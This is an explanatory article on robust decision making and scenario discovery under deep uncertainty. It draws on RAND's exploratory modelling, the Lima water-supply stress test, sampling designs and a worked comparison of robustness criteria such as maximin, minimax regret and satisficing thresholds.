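# Robust decision making and scenario discovery under deep uncertainty

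## Why plans are tested against many futures instead of one forecast

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a plan when nobody can predict the future with confidence. Analysts run a computer model of the problem hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record how well each plan does. They then look for the conditions under which a plan fails, and use what they find to improve the plan or pick another. RDM was developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in the United States, and is best known for its use in decisions with long-term consequences, such as those about water supply, flood protection and climate policy.

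A plan is a course of action under test, also called a "strategy" or "policy" in the literature. A future is one complete set of values for everything uncertain in the analysis, such as sea level rise, population growth and construction costs. The ensemble is the database of model runs, each of which records how one plan performs in one future. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to search that database for a few simple conditions that separate the runs in which a plan fails from the rest.

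### What makes uncertainty deep

RDM is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its futures are, or how to value the outcomes. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), takes this definition from RAND work of 2003. RAND's current overview page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, gives it in nearly the same words.

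Any one of these disagreements is enough. Suppose a city is considering a dike. Its engineers may disagree about whether the dike will draw new residents onto the land behind it, which is a dispute about how the system works. They may agree on that but disagree about how fast the sea will rise, which is a dispute about likelihood. Or they may agree on both but disagree about whether a cheaper wall justifies the loss of a wetland, which is a dispute about values that more flood data would not settle.

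In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can reliably quantify, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Kalra and colleagues use car crashes as an example of risk, because ample past records let anyone calculate the chance of a crash. No such records exist for estimating land use or global economic growth several decades from now, and nobody can check those estimates before the decision must be made.

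Even a rough probability can mislead planners, because forecasters tend to be surer than they should be. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists give a range that they believe has a 90 percent chance of containing the next year's change in US GDP. The actual figure fell outside that range in six of the eighteen years from 1993 to 2010, when about two misses would be expected. Forecasts of US energy use from the 1970s did worse. They extended a century-old relationship between output and energy consumption, and nearly all of them were too high because the 1973 oil shock set off large gains in efficiency. These are selected examples and do not prove that every long-range forecast is poor, but the GDP forecasts looked only one year ahead.

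Research does not always narrow the range of possible futures. For some parts of Africa, some climate models project that the end of this century will be wetter than today, while others project that it will be drier. Kalra and colleagues point out that uncertainty about climate impacts may grow as scientists study more of the system.

### Two orders of work

Most policy analysis starts by settling the assumptions. Analysts agree on a forecast, or on a probability for each possible future, and then rank the options under it. Kalra and colleagues call this "agree on assumptions"; others call it "predict-then-act". Their main example is whether to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, at a cost of about $20 billion. The standard calculation adds up the losses that the system would avoid, discounted to present value:

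B = Σ pₙ · dₙ / (1 + δ)ⁿ, summed over the years n = 0 to T

Here pₙ is the chance of a category 5 hurricane hitting the city in year n, dₙ is the loss if one does, δ is the discount rate and T is the lifetime of the system. The starting estimates are a 1 in 500 chance each year and a loss of $25 billion, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. If that loss grows with the economy at 3 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate cancels the growth, and the benefit is $50 million times the number of years, or $6 billion over about 120 years. At 7 percent, distant years count for little and the benefit shrinks to $1.3 billion. US regulations require analysts to try both rates. The project loses $14 billion at 3 percent and $18.7 billion at 7 percent (the working paper gives $18.3 billion, a subtraction error).

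The conclusion depends on inputs that can be disputed. The table gives the benefit, in billions of dollars, under three sets of assumptions that Kalra and colleagues consider defensible.

| Assumption | 7% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane risk stays at 1 in 500; losses of $25 billion | 1.3 | 6 |
| Risk rises fivefold over the century | 2.4 | 23 |
| Risk rises fivefold and losses reach $60 billion | 4.8 | 46 |

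The project costs $20 billion, so it fails in four cells and passes in two. When the analysis also allows for the system's side effects and for aversion to risk and inequality, the benefit can range from $0.6 billion to $140 billion.

The analysts could attach a probability to each possibility and take the average. Suppose they believe there is a one-third chance that the hurricane risk stays constant and a two-thirds chance that it rises fivefold. With the 3 percent figures and the lower losses, the average benefit is (1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 23), or about $17.3 billion, and the project narrowly fails. If they had put the chance of a fivefold rise above 82 percent, it would have passed. The decision then depends on this probability, and as Kalra and colleagues note, there is no strong method for estimating it because past hurricanes are a poor guide to an unprecedented climate.

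This order of work also invites political dispute, because the parties know that the assumptions drive the answer and press for those that favour the option they already want. The process can then stall before anyone has compared the options. If it does not stall, it can produce a brittle plan, one that is best under the agreed forecast but poor or disastrous under another.

The alternative, "agree on decisions", reverses the order. Analysts start with the plans and test each one under many sets of assumptions, including those each party believes, without first deciding which are likely. They then identify the conditions under which a plan no longer meets its goals, such as, for a dike, unexpectedly high seas combined with rapid building on the land behind it. Only then do the parties debate whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, and whether to raise the dike, restrict building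 or accept the danger. For New Orleans, analysts can use the same arithmetic to ask how sure we must be that the risk will rise fivefold before protection is worth $20 billion, which is a more useful question than "What is the benefit?"

The reversal lets people agree on a plan while they still disagree about the future. The working paper also gives a hypothetical example in which four experts advise a local government on managing a forested river basin. They disagree about whether rainfall will rise or fall and about future demand for timber. One plan has the highest value if the future resembles the past, but the lowest if rainfall and timber demand both increase. Two other plans do reasonably well in nearly all of the futures the four experts expect, so the experts could agree on either one without agreeing about rainfall.

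Testing plans against many futures changes the order of the work, but a team can still use the same measures, such as net present value. It also makes it easier to keep several measures separate, such as money spent and lives saved, because it does not depend on a single ranking.

Analysts still have to consider likelihood at the end, but only for a few conditions. Somebody also has to choose the range of futures, which gives the parties something new to dispute, since a range that leaves out a plan's worst conditions will make the plan look better than it is. The working paper is an advocate's account, since two of its seven authors were at RAND, including Robert Lempert, one of RDM's originators.

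### When a forecast is the better guide

Kalra and colleagues write that choosing the best plan for a forecast would be appropriate if knowledge allowed accurate forecasts. When the parties also agree on how to value the outcomes, cost-benefit analysis gives them a clear ranking of the plans, which a stress test usually does not.

A robust choice can also do worse on average. The working paper compares a crop that yields steadily in any weather with one that yields more in normal rain and fails otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the steady crop gives 6 tonnes per hectare every year, while the other gives 10 tonnes in a normal year and nothing in an abnormal one. The risky crop has the higher average whenever the chance of normal rain exceeds 60 percent. If good records put that chance at 80 percent, it averages 8 tonnes, and a farmer who always plants the steady crop gives up a quarter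 of that average harvest. A farmer with insurance or savings should therefore plant the risky crop. A farmer without either may still prefer the steady one, because one year in five would bring no harvest at all. But if experts dispute whether the chance is 50 or 80 percent, no farmer can choose by average yield alone, because the two estimates favor different crops.

Advocates of the newer methods sometimes make stronger claims than this. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that prediction-based tools can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He limits this claim to conditions of complexity and deep uncertainty, so it is no reason for a safety engineer with decades of crash data to set that data aside.

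### Origins in combat modelling

RAND came to distinguish problems that allow prediction from problems that do not through its work for the US military. Critics had been attacking large simulation models since the 1970s as bad science, an excuse for not thinking, or even fraud, and combat models were an obvious target. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, the RAND analyst Hodges (1991) wrote that the field's central models were almost entirely unvalidated, meaning that nobody had adequately checked their results against real events, and that most never would be validated.

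Some of the reasons were practical, since data from earlier wars were spotty and nobody could be sure how far they applied to the next one. Others came from the models themselves. Hodges cites RAND colleagues who studied simple models in which one side withdraws once the balance of forces passes a threshold, and found that tiny changes in the inputs could change the outcome.

Hodges used "bad model" to mean one that the analyst finds realistic enough but that conflicts with some of the evidence, is grossly implausible in some respect, or has no evidence for or against it. He argued that such a model still has six legitimate uses: organising data, driving an automatic management system that people judge by its results, supporting an argument from a worst or best case, prompting ideas, illustrating an idea in order to sell it, and training people.

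In an argument from a best case, a false model can support a sound conclusion if the analyst knows in which direction the model is wrong. The Air Force's models of spare parts assumed that parts fail more predictably than they really do. That assumption favours a rigid supply system, which depends on predicting failures. If a flexible system still performs better in the models, its advantage should be larger in reality.

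Without an argument of this kind, a bad model can be used to generate ideas but not to establish them. Hodges illustrated this with a joke in which a research team draws up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, pays his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in, and keeps only the charts it can plausibly explain. Logically, he wrote, the team would be in the same position as if a combat model had supplied the numbers.

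Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a RAND note for the US Army, turned these observations into a general approach. He argued that the failed models differed from successful ones because experiments could not check their predictions. Critics had blamed the models' size or poor software, but some enormous programs in old programming languages, such as digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions, had been great successes. Their predictions could be tested, whereas nobody can stage a world war several times to see whether a combat model is right. Modellers who cannot run the experiment tend to add detail instead, which he thought provides only an illusion of realism.

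Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which presented the idea to a wider audience, distinguishes two ways of using a model. In consolidative modelling, analysts combine what they know into a single model and use it as a stand-in for the real system. This is the right approach when they can test the model. In exploratory modelling, they treat each run as a computational experiment that works out what would follow if a particular set of guesses were true, and they don't treat any run as the forecast. The same program can be used either way.

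Analysts explore by varying the model's inputs and, where they can, its structure, and they look for conclusions that hold across all the plausible versions. Bankes called the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination", since even simple models can surprise the people who built them. But the result of the work is an argument that others can inspect, and a model run may be one step in it. He compared the computer to a blackboard, because nobody accepts a proof just because it appeared on one. He also admitted that no team can run every plausible model. Analysts have to sample, using judgment about where the critical cases lie, and their picture of the possible outcomes improves only gradually as they do more runs.

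### From exploratory modelling to RDM

RDM joins exploratory modelling to three older practices. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, names them as decision analysis, the use of scenarios, and assumption-based planning, a technique for finding the assumptions on which a plan depends. The result belongs to a family of methods known as decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). According to RAND, the members share an emphasis on considering many plausible futures, on preferring robust plans to plans that are optimal for a best estimate, and on adjusting plans as new information arrives. Three relatives of RDM appear often in the literature:

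- Dynamic adaptive pathways maps out sequences of actions and the thresholds at which planners should switch from one to the next, for example from one set of flood defences to another if the sea rises faster than expected.
- Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan falls below an acceptable result.
- Decision scaling first finds the climate conditions under which a system, such as a reservoir, stops working acceptably, and only then consults climate projections about how likely those conditions are.

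These methods have also drawn interest outside RAND. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has drawn increasingly on these ideas over 25 years, partly to include findings that matter for policy but in which scientists have lower confidence.

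An RDM analysis goes through five steps:

1. Frame the decision with the people involved: their goals, the plans open to them, the uncertainties and the models, usually in a table known as XLRM.
2. Run every plan through many futures to build the ensemble.
3. Search the ensemble for the conditions under which a plan misses its goals.
4. Compare the plans' strengths and costs in light of those conditions, using a chosen criterion of robustness.
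5. Design better plans, or add futures that the parties think are missing, and run the analysis again.

The group often returns to the first step after finding a weakness in the third, because the weakness reveals a goal someone forgot to state or a plan nobody had thought to propose.

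## Framing the decision and generating the futures

A team records its framing of the decision in an XLRM table. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that decision makers cannot control. L stands for policy levers, the actions they can take. M stands for measures of performance, which define success. R stands for the relationships that link actions and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a simulation model.

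Lima, Peru, gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year and draws nearly all its water from three river basins. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a $2.3 billion master plan of twelve projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, and was considering two more. Kalra, Groves and colleagues tested the plan with SEDAPAL's staff and reported the work in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (2015). Their XLRM table, slightly simplified, is below.

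| Category | Entries for Lima |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Water demand in 2040; river flow; whether three difficult projects can go ahead |
| Levers (L) | The twelve projects in the master plan; two additional projects; the construction budget (efficiency and demand management appear in brackets, and the team did not analyse them) |
| Relationships (R) | A model of the city's water system, built with the planning software WEAP; an interactive tool for combining projects |
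| Measures (M) | Share of demand met each month; cost |

SEDAPAL defined a reliable supply as one that meets at least 90 percent of demand in at least 90 percent of months. Each model run covers 540 months, so a plan passes in a given future if it meets at least 90 percent of demand in at least 486 of them.

Some of these entries, such as the citywide supply measure, are value judgments. Eastern and Southern Lima make up only 8 percent of demand, so the city could meet 92 percent of its demand and pass while both areas received no water. The team also looked at supply by region, but to compare the cost-effectiveness of projects. A measure based on the worst-served district would reveal such a shortfall, but a participant has to ask for it.

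SEDAPAL also limited the levers because it was exploring ways to reduce demand separately and wanted the study to focus on its construction projects. The team met with regulators, municipal authorities and non-governmental organisations and adjusted the scope in response, but it was the utility's planners who worked on the analysis week by week.

Other studies have had a narrower frame. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* covers a water wholesaler whose member agencies serve about 19 million people. After consulting water managers from other agencies, a small group of district planners and RAND researchers framed the analysis and tested only the district's existing plan.

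### Setting the ranges

Analysts then need a lower and an upper limit for each uncertain factor. For water demand in Lima, the team collected four projections of the 2040 population and four of water use per person, from SEDAPAL, Peru's statistics institute and a German development agency. The lowest pair, 11.7 million people using 63 cubic metres a year each, gives about 737 million cubic metres. The highest pair, 17.3 million people using 102 cubic metres, gives about 1,770 million. The team set the range at 730 to 1,790 million. Demand at the time was 855 million, and SEDAPAL had planned for growth of 30 percent, to roughly 1,110 million.

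River flow was harder because no model converted rainfall into river flow for these basins. Across 15 climate models and three emissions scenarios, the largest projected fall in monthly rainfall was 60 percent and the largest rise was 90 percent. The team assumed that river flow changes by the same percentage as rainfall and applied these changes to 45 years of monthly flow records.

There are only two cases for project feasibility. In one, all fourteen projects can go ahead. In the other, three cannot, two because SEDAPAL lacks full jurisdiction over them and one because it would carry water from the Amazon region to Lima through a tunnel.

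### Spreading a few hundred runs

The most thorough way to cover the ranges is a full grid, in which analysts choose a few levels of each factor and run every combination. Ten factors at five levels each require 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, runs. At five minutes per run, testing one plan this way with the Lima model would take a single computer about 93 years, and an eleventh factor would multiply that time by five.

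Latin hypercube sampling covers each factor evenly but does not try every combination. To draw n futures, a program cuts each factor's range into n equal intervals and picks one value from each interval. It then combines the values at random across factors, using each value once.

The table shows five futures sampled from Lima's ranges, using the midpoint of each interval. The last two columns come from an invented system that can deliver 1,200 million cubic metres a year at historical river flows, and proportionally more or less as the flows change.

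| Future | Demand (million m³ a year) | Change in river flow | Water available (million m³ a year) | Demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836 | +15% | 1,380 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,048 | −45% | 660 | 63% |
| 3 | 1,260 | +75% | 2,100 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,472 | −15% | 1,020 | 69% |
| 5 | 1,684 | +45% | 1,740 | 100% |

A five-by-five grid would need 25 runs and would still try only five values of each factor. But five runs leave large gaps. If demand reached 1,684 million and river flow stayed the same, the system would meet only 71 percent of demand, and none of the five futures is close to that combination. The system fails in futures 2 and 4, where river flow falls, so a reader who saw only these five runs might wrongly conclude that demand does not matter.

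The Lima team drew 300 combinations of demand and river flow, so each demand interval is about 3.5 million cubic metres wide. It paired each combination with both feasibility conditions, giving 600 futures. Kalra and colleagues call 300 arbitrary and say that 250 or 500 might have worked as well. They judged it sufficient because the runs showed clearly where plans passed and failed, and they suggest adding runs wherever the results remain ambiguous.

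A common rule of thumb is ten runs per uncertain factor, which would have meant only 30 or 40 for Lima. That is enough for a first look, but not for finding failures that require several extreme values at once. A random future has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in the worst tenth of each of two independent factors, so 300 runs will contain about three such futures. For three factors the chance is 1 in 1,000, and 300 runs will most likely contain none.

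Analysts can also combine a sample with a grid. In Southern California, the team used 100 climate futures plus one with no change in climate. It crossed these with four projections of housing and household water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of conditions for pumping water from the San Francisco Bay-Delta, and two outcomes for a contested project called the California WaterFix (built in the 2030s or delayed beyond the study period). This gave 101 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 4,848 futures. Including the possible delay proved sensible, since the WaterFix's backers later withdrew its permit application.

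Considering more plans multiplies the work in the same way. In *Multichoice Modeling*, Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts usually narrow the options to a few candidates before they examine the uncertainty, so they never see how most combinations would perform. They propose sampling the choices along with the uncertainties. To compare every combination reliably, they recommend N = 100 · |S| · (d + 1) runs, where |S| is the number of allowed combinations and d is the number of uncertain factors. Lima's fourteen projects, each either built or not, allow 16,384 combinations. With demand, wet-season flow and dry-season flow as the uncertain factors, the formula gives about 6.6 million runs, which at five minutes each is not much better than the full grid. The researchers accept smaller samples for comparing a few choices at a time, which is probably the practical way to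 use the idea when the model is slow.

Each row of the finished ensemble holds the plan, the value of every uncertain factor, and the result on every measure. The ensemble needs no column for probability. If analysts store the actual result, such as 69 percent of demand met, as well as whether the plan passed, they can reclassify the rows without running the model again should the parties later raise the goal from 90 percent to 95.

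### What the sampled futures can miss

An inconsistency in the Lima document shows how a narrow range can hide a plan's weakness. The main text gives a 2040 population of up to 15.5 million and water use of up to about 240 litres per person a day, which multiply to about 1,360 million cubic metres a year. The appendix gives the higher figures above, and the sample uses those. Suppose a plan fails whenever demand exceeds 1,400 million cubic metres a year. It fails in about 37 percent of futures over the sampled range of 730 to 1,790 million. If the range stopped at 1,360 million, the plan would never fail, and the analysts would report no weakness.

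Omitting a factor has the same effect and is harder to notice. The Lima team generated its futures by scaling the historical flow records, which made each dry spell deeper or shallower but left the order of wet and dry years unchanged. None of the futures could therefore include a drought longer than any in the 45-year record. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), a second study, addressed this problem, noting that the first had dealt with long-term trends and infrastructure for increasing supply.

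Factors that move together cause a different problem, because standard sampling designs usually treat them as independent. A city that draws on two rivers, for example, might run short only when both are in the driest fifth of their ranges. If the analysts sample the rivers independently, this happens in 1 future in 25, or about 12 of 300. If the rivers rise and fall together because the same storms feed them, it happens in 1 future in 5, or 60 of 300. Independent sampling can also produce too many failures, by including combinations of factors that could hardly occur.

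The Southern California team dealt with this by having each climate future set the temperature and rainfall trends for all four source regions together. The temperature trends in particular are strongly correlated. The team also let groundwater yields fall only in futures where local rainfall fell. The Lima team combined demand and river flow at random. This seems reasonable for a city where weather barely affects water use, but it would be wrong if the dry years that shrink the rivers also drive people from the countryside into the city.

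### Can the choice of futures be neutral?

Analysts sometimes call an even, independent sample "scenario-neutral" because it treats no combination of factors as more likely than another. Julianne Quinn and colleagues tested this claim in a 2020 article in *Earth's Future*. They used a model of the Upper Colorado River Basin to examine how droughts could affect each of its hundreds of water users, who hold legal rights of different seniority.

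According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the researchers repeated the analysis with four experimental designs. Some futures drew on climate projections, some on reconstructions of river flow from before modern records, and some were scenario-neutral samples centred on the past century. The distribution of shortages among users and the factors that seemed most worth monitoring both differed starkly between designs. This matters because planners use such analyses to decide which changes to watch for and when to revise a plan.

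Reed (2020), a co-author of the study, concludes more broadly in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is no strictly neutral way to explore complex problems of this kind, so analysts should experiment with the sampling design as well as the model. For Lima, this could mean repeating the stress test with demand and river flow linked, and with flows taken from longer droughts, then keeping only the conclusions that hold each time.

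The evidence comes from one river basin with unusually intricate water law, so it does not show how large the effect is elsewhere. It does count against the claim, which users of RDM might be tempted to make, that they assume nothing about likelihood. An even sample over a chosen range already gives some conditions more weight than others, and a result such as "the plan fails in 37 percent of futures" depends on that choice. People can still test plans before they agree on probabilities. Analysts who work from a single forecast have the same problem more severely, since they have chosen only one future.

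Adding the right factors can also overturn assumptions about who is at risk. In a follow-up study of the same basin, Antonia Hadjimichael and colleagues considered changes in human demand as well as climate, and looked at individual users instead of whole sectors. Reed reports that holders of senior rights, who get water first in a shortage, were not always less vulnerable than others. Neighbouring farmers with similar rights sometimes faced very different risks.

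### Shocks and model structure

So far, each future has been a set of numbers that analysts feed into one model. But the model itself may be wrong, and a wider range of inputs will not reveal the error. Lima's rule that river flow changes in proportion to rainfall is one assumption that could be wrong. If a 30 percent fall in rain actually cut river flow by half, every dry future in the ensemble would be too mild.

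The operating rules are also part of the structure. In Lima's model, changes in wet-season flow hardly affect reliability, because SEDAPAL gives priority to filling its reservoirs in those months and the rivers often carry more than the reservoirs can hold. The team therefore described its results using only demand and dry-season flow, but warned that a change in how SEDAPAL runs the system could alter this.

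The problem is common in other fields. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most energy studies that examine uncertainty vary only the input data, and that methods for varying model structure are less mature. Solar power was largely absent from the projections of energy models around 2000 and is now central to energy planning. Elder and colleagues think people gave the projections too much authority, but they do not think modellers should have foreseen solar's rise.

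The added detail that Bankes criticised also limits exploration, because a more detailed model takes longer to run and analysts can test fewer futures. Elder and colleagues recommend simpler models and more exploration. They also caution that a few hundred runs can mislead analysts into thinking they have covered everything, since the most important uncertainties may lie outside the model. In that case, they advise analysts to say so plainly and look for explanations of the results that others can test without the model.

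Analysts can include model structure in the ensemble as another uncertain factor by running two or three versions of the model and recording in each row which version they used. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, takes this approach further. It starts from cross-impact balance, a method in which experts score how strongly the state of one factor promotes or hinders the states of another. Analysts add up the scores for each state, and a factor settles in the state with the highest total.

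Suppose that experts think high energy prices add 2 points to "many heat pumps" and subtract 2 from "few", while a cut in subsidies subtracts 1 from "many" and adds 1 to "few". "Many" then wins by +1 to −1. If the true effect of prices is only half a point in each direction, "few" wins by +0.5 to −0.5. The inputs are the same, and only the assumption about how the system works differs.

Ross runs such a model in four ways:

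- with an unusually strong shock in a single period;
- with a different table of influences for each storyline, combined with shocks of a different size;
- with influences drawn at random from an uncertain table, where the uncertainty can widen over time;
- with ordinary random disturbances only, as a baseline.

Ross separates temporary shocks from different views of how the system works because analysts often present future outcomes as a single band between a minimum and a maximum. A reader of the band cannot tell whether the extremes come from a shock, which a reserve might absorb, or from a different view of the system, which might call for another plan. The separation is only partial, since the storylines differ in both their influences and their shocks, and Ross warns against attributing the gaps between the four sets of runs to any one cause. The scores are also expert judgments that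 nobody has checked against data, so the method can find possibilities but cannot show how likely they are.

### Returning to the frame

Practitioners respond to these objections by revisiting the framing after each round, when the group can add a factor, widen a range or change the goal.

The Lima project worked this way to some extent. The team held its first workshop in December 2013, then presented early findings and adjusted the scope in April 2014. After finding where the master plan failed, it went back to the first step and built smaller combinations of projects, which it reviewed with SEDAPAL that October. Its final report recommended further analysis that would include water saving alongside new supply. The 2019 drought study used methods for deep uncertainty to look at shorter-term risks and considered responses other than increasing supply.

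Iteration corrects only the omissions that someone notices. The Lima team could see from its runs that the master plan failed in some futures, but not that the ensemble lacked long droughts. Correcting that kind of omission depends on people who know the system from outside the model, such as reservoir operators or residents of the districts that lose water first.

Whether a team can change the question partway through also depends on its contract. Kalra and colleagues observe that clients often ask analysts for a detailed technical approach before they have met the people involved, and then measure progress against it. They say the Lima project's flexibility let them change methods halfway through. A team with a fixed scope of work can easily rerun its model with new numbers, but it may have no time or money left to change the question.

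## Measuring whether a plan is robust

An ensemble may hold hundreds of results for each plan, and one plan seldom beats another in all of them. To call a plan robust, analysts need a robustness criterion ("robustness metric" in much of the literature), which is a rule that turns the plan's results into a single score. The common criteria reflect different ideas of what makes a plan safe, and they can rank the same plans differently.

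Suppose a city is choosing among three water projects. Plan A is a large reservoir, Plan C is a desalination plant that works equally well in any weather, and Plan B combines a smaller reservoir with some desalination. The table gives each plan's net benefit in four futures, in millions of dollars, with its regret in brackets. A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its net benefit and that of the best available plan in that future.

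| Plan | 1: wet | 2: normal | 3: dry | 4: very dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 60 (10) | 50 (5) | 10 (35) |
| B | 70 (30) | 70 (0) | 55 (0) | 30 (15) |
| C | 45 (55) | 45 (25) | 45 (10) | 45 (0) |

### Six ways to score a plan

In the formulas below, v(p, f) is the result of plan p in future f, n is the number of futures, and t is a threshold that the decision makers choose. Regret is r(p, f) = max v(q, f) − v(p, f), where the maximum is over all available plans q.

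| Criterion | Score of plan p | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Lowest v(p, f); higher is better | 10 | 30 | 45 | C |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.5 | w · highest v(p, f) + (1 − w) · lowest v(p, f); higher is better | 55 | 50 | 45 | A |
| Laplace | Σ v(p, f) / n; higher is better | 55 | 56.25 | 45 | B |
| Savage | Highest r(p, f); lower is better | 35 | 30 | 55 | B |
| Starr, t = 55 | Share of futures with v(p, f) ≥ t; higher is better | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0/4 | B |
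| Regret threshold, t = 10 | Share of futures with r(p, f) ≤ t; higher is better | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | A |

Under Wald's criterion, also called maximin, a plan's score is its worst result. C ranks first because its worst result, 45, is the highest. The rule suits a city that could not recover from a bad outcome, but it can lead to much worse results in other futures. By choosing C over B, the city gains 15 in the very dry future but gives up 25 in both the wet and normal futures and 10 in the dry one.

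Hurwicz's criterion scores each plan by a weighted average of its worst and best results, where the decision maker chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for the best result. A weight of 0 gives Wald's ranking, and a weight of 1 ranks plans by their best result alone, a rule known as maximax. Here C ranks first when w is below 0.375, A when it is above 0.4, and B only between those values. The score depends only on the best and worst results, so if A's results in the normal and dry futures were only 10, its score would still be 55.

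Laplace's criterion is a plain average. It follows the principle of insufficient reason, which holds that futures should be treated as equally likely when there are no grounds for thinking one more likely than another. B ranks first on this criterion, but by only slightly more than a million dollars.

Under Savage's minimax regret criterion, the best plan is the one whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) suggests using regret when planners worry about spending heavily on infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary, because regret measures the cost of that mistake.

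Regret also depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose someone proposes plan D, an emergency pipeline that yields 90 in the very dry future and 10 in each of the others. The largest regrets become 80 for A, 60 for B, 55 for C and 90 for D. D ranks last, but adding it moves first place from B to C. Analysts therefore have to recalculate every regret when the fifth step of RDM adds new plans.

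Starr's domain criterion measures how much of the range of futures a plan handles acceptably. In practice, analysts usually calculate the share of sampled futures in which the plan meets a performance threshold. SEDAPAL's reliability standard can serve as this threshold. The ranking of plans depends heavily on where analysts set the threshold. In the example, C passes in all four futures and ranks first at a threshold of 40. At 55, B ranks first, and at 80 only A passes in any future.

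The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best possible one. Sometimes the threshold comes from outside, as when a regulator demands a failure rate below one in a million per year. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, argues that people often satisfice even when they talk about maximising. For example, stockbrokers may advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast about beating other brokers.

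RDM studies often combine regret with satisficing by favouring the plan that keeps its regret at or below a threshold in as many futures as possible. If the city accepts a regret of up to 10, A qualifies in three futures and the other plans in two each. This lead is fragile, because A ranks first alone only when the threshold is at least 10 and below 15. At 15 it ties with B, and at 30 B qualifies in all four futures.

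Each of the three plans ranks first under at least one criterion. A party that sees the results before the group chooses a criterion can therefore argue for whichever one ranks its preferred plan first. Groups can reduce this problem by choosing the criterion and threshold when they frame the decision. They can still apply other criteria later to see whether the choice matters.

### How often the criteria disagree

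McPhail and colleagues explain why robustness criteria disagree by dividing their calculation into three steps. Analysts first keep the raw results, convert them to regrets, or mark each one as a pass or a fail. They then choose which futures to use, such as the worst one, a few percentiles or the whole set. Finally, they combine the selected values into one number, for instance by averaging them or measuring their spread. Two criteria that match on these steps should usually rank plans alike.

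The researchers tested this on three sets of plans:

- 72 ways of expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, in 125 futures;
- 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como, Italy, in 28 climate scenarios;
- 11 sequences of flood-protection measures for a hypothetical river modelled on a Dutch branch of the Rhine, in 3,000 futures.

They applied ten criteria to each set and counted how often two criteria ranked a pair of plans in the same order. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

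| Criteria compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Savage | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Wald and Laplace | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Wald and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Laplace and "peakedness" | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

Laplace's average, which uses every future, and minimax regret, which uses only a plan's worst regret, rarely gave different rankings. Combining the values, the last of the three steps, had the most influence. Peakedness, which describes the shape of the distribution of a plan's results, ranked plans very differently from the average.

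Wald's and Laplace's criteria had low agreement in Adelaide because many plans scored zero in their worst future on the measure used, the share of years in which supply meets demand. Wald's criterion gave all these plans the same score, while Laplace's average could still distinguish them. A team that finds such ties can relax Wald's criterion, for instance by using the tenth-worst future instead of the worst.

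According to McPhail and colleagues, two plans keep the same order under any criterion if one beats the other in every future. This is true of the six criteria above, apart from possible ties, but not of criteria that measure only spread. One of the ten, "undesirable deviations", adds up how far a plan's worse results fall below its own median. Plan C's result is 45 in every future, so it gets the best possible score, zero. A plan with results of 46, 60, 80 and 100 would score worse, although it beats C in every future. Planners should therefore use measures of spread only alongside a measure of how good the results are.

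The comparison also left out the share of futures in which a plan meets a threshold, so it gives no direct evidence about the kind of criterion RDM uses most. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) did examine such criteria in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* According to McPhail and colleagues, that paper compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures and found that the choice of measure could significantly change which plan ranked highest. The two regret measures tended to agree with each other.

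In 2016, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti compared five decision criteria (Wald, maximax, Hurwicz, Savage and Laplace) for managing Lake Como. The lake's operators have to balance the needs of farmers, who need it nearly full at the start of summer, against those of the city of Como, which floods when the lake is too high. According to McPhail and colleagues, Giuliani and Castelletti found that a criterion that does not match the decision maker's attitude to risk can make the system's performance look worse than it would be.

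Different robustness criteria can lead to the same choice. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, describes a study of climate policy that compared maximin, maximax and minimax. When economic growth or the cost of cutting emissions was uncertain, all three recommended a gradual increase in effort over a steep one. When several criteria agree, the group does not need to settle which one is right.

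When robustness measures rank plans differently, McPhail and colleagues advise choosing a measure that suits the problem. A city that must not run out of water has a hard limit, so a pass-or-fail threshold fits. If the consequences of failure are severe, planners should give more weight to extreme futures. A programme to restore a stream on a fixed budget can reasonably aim for the best average result.

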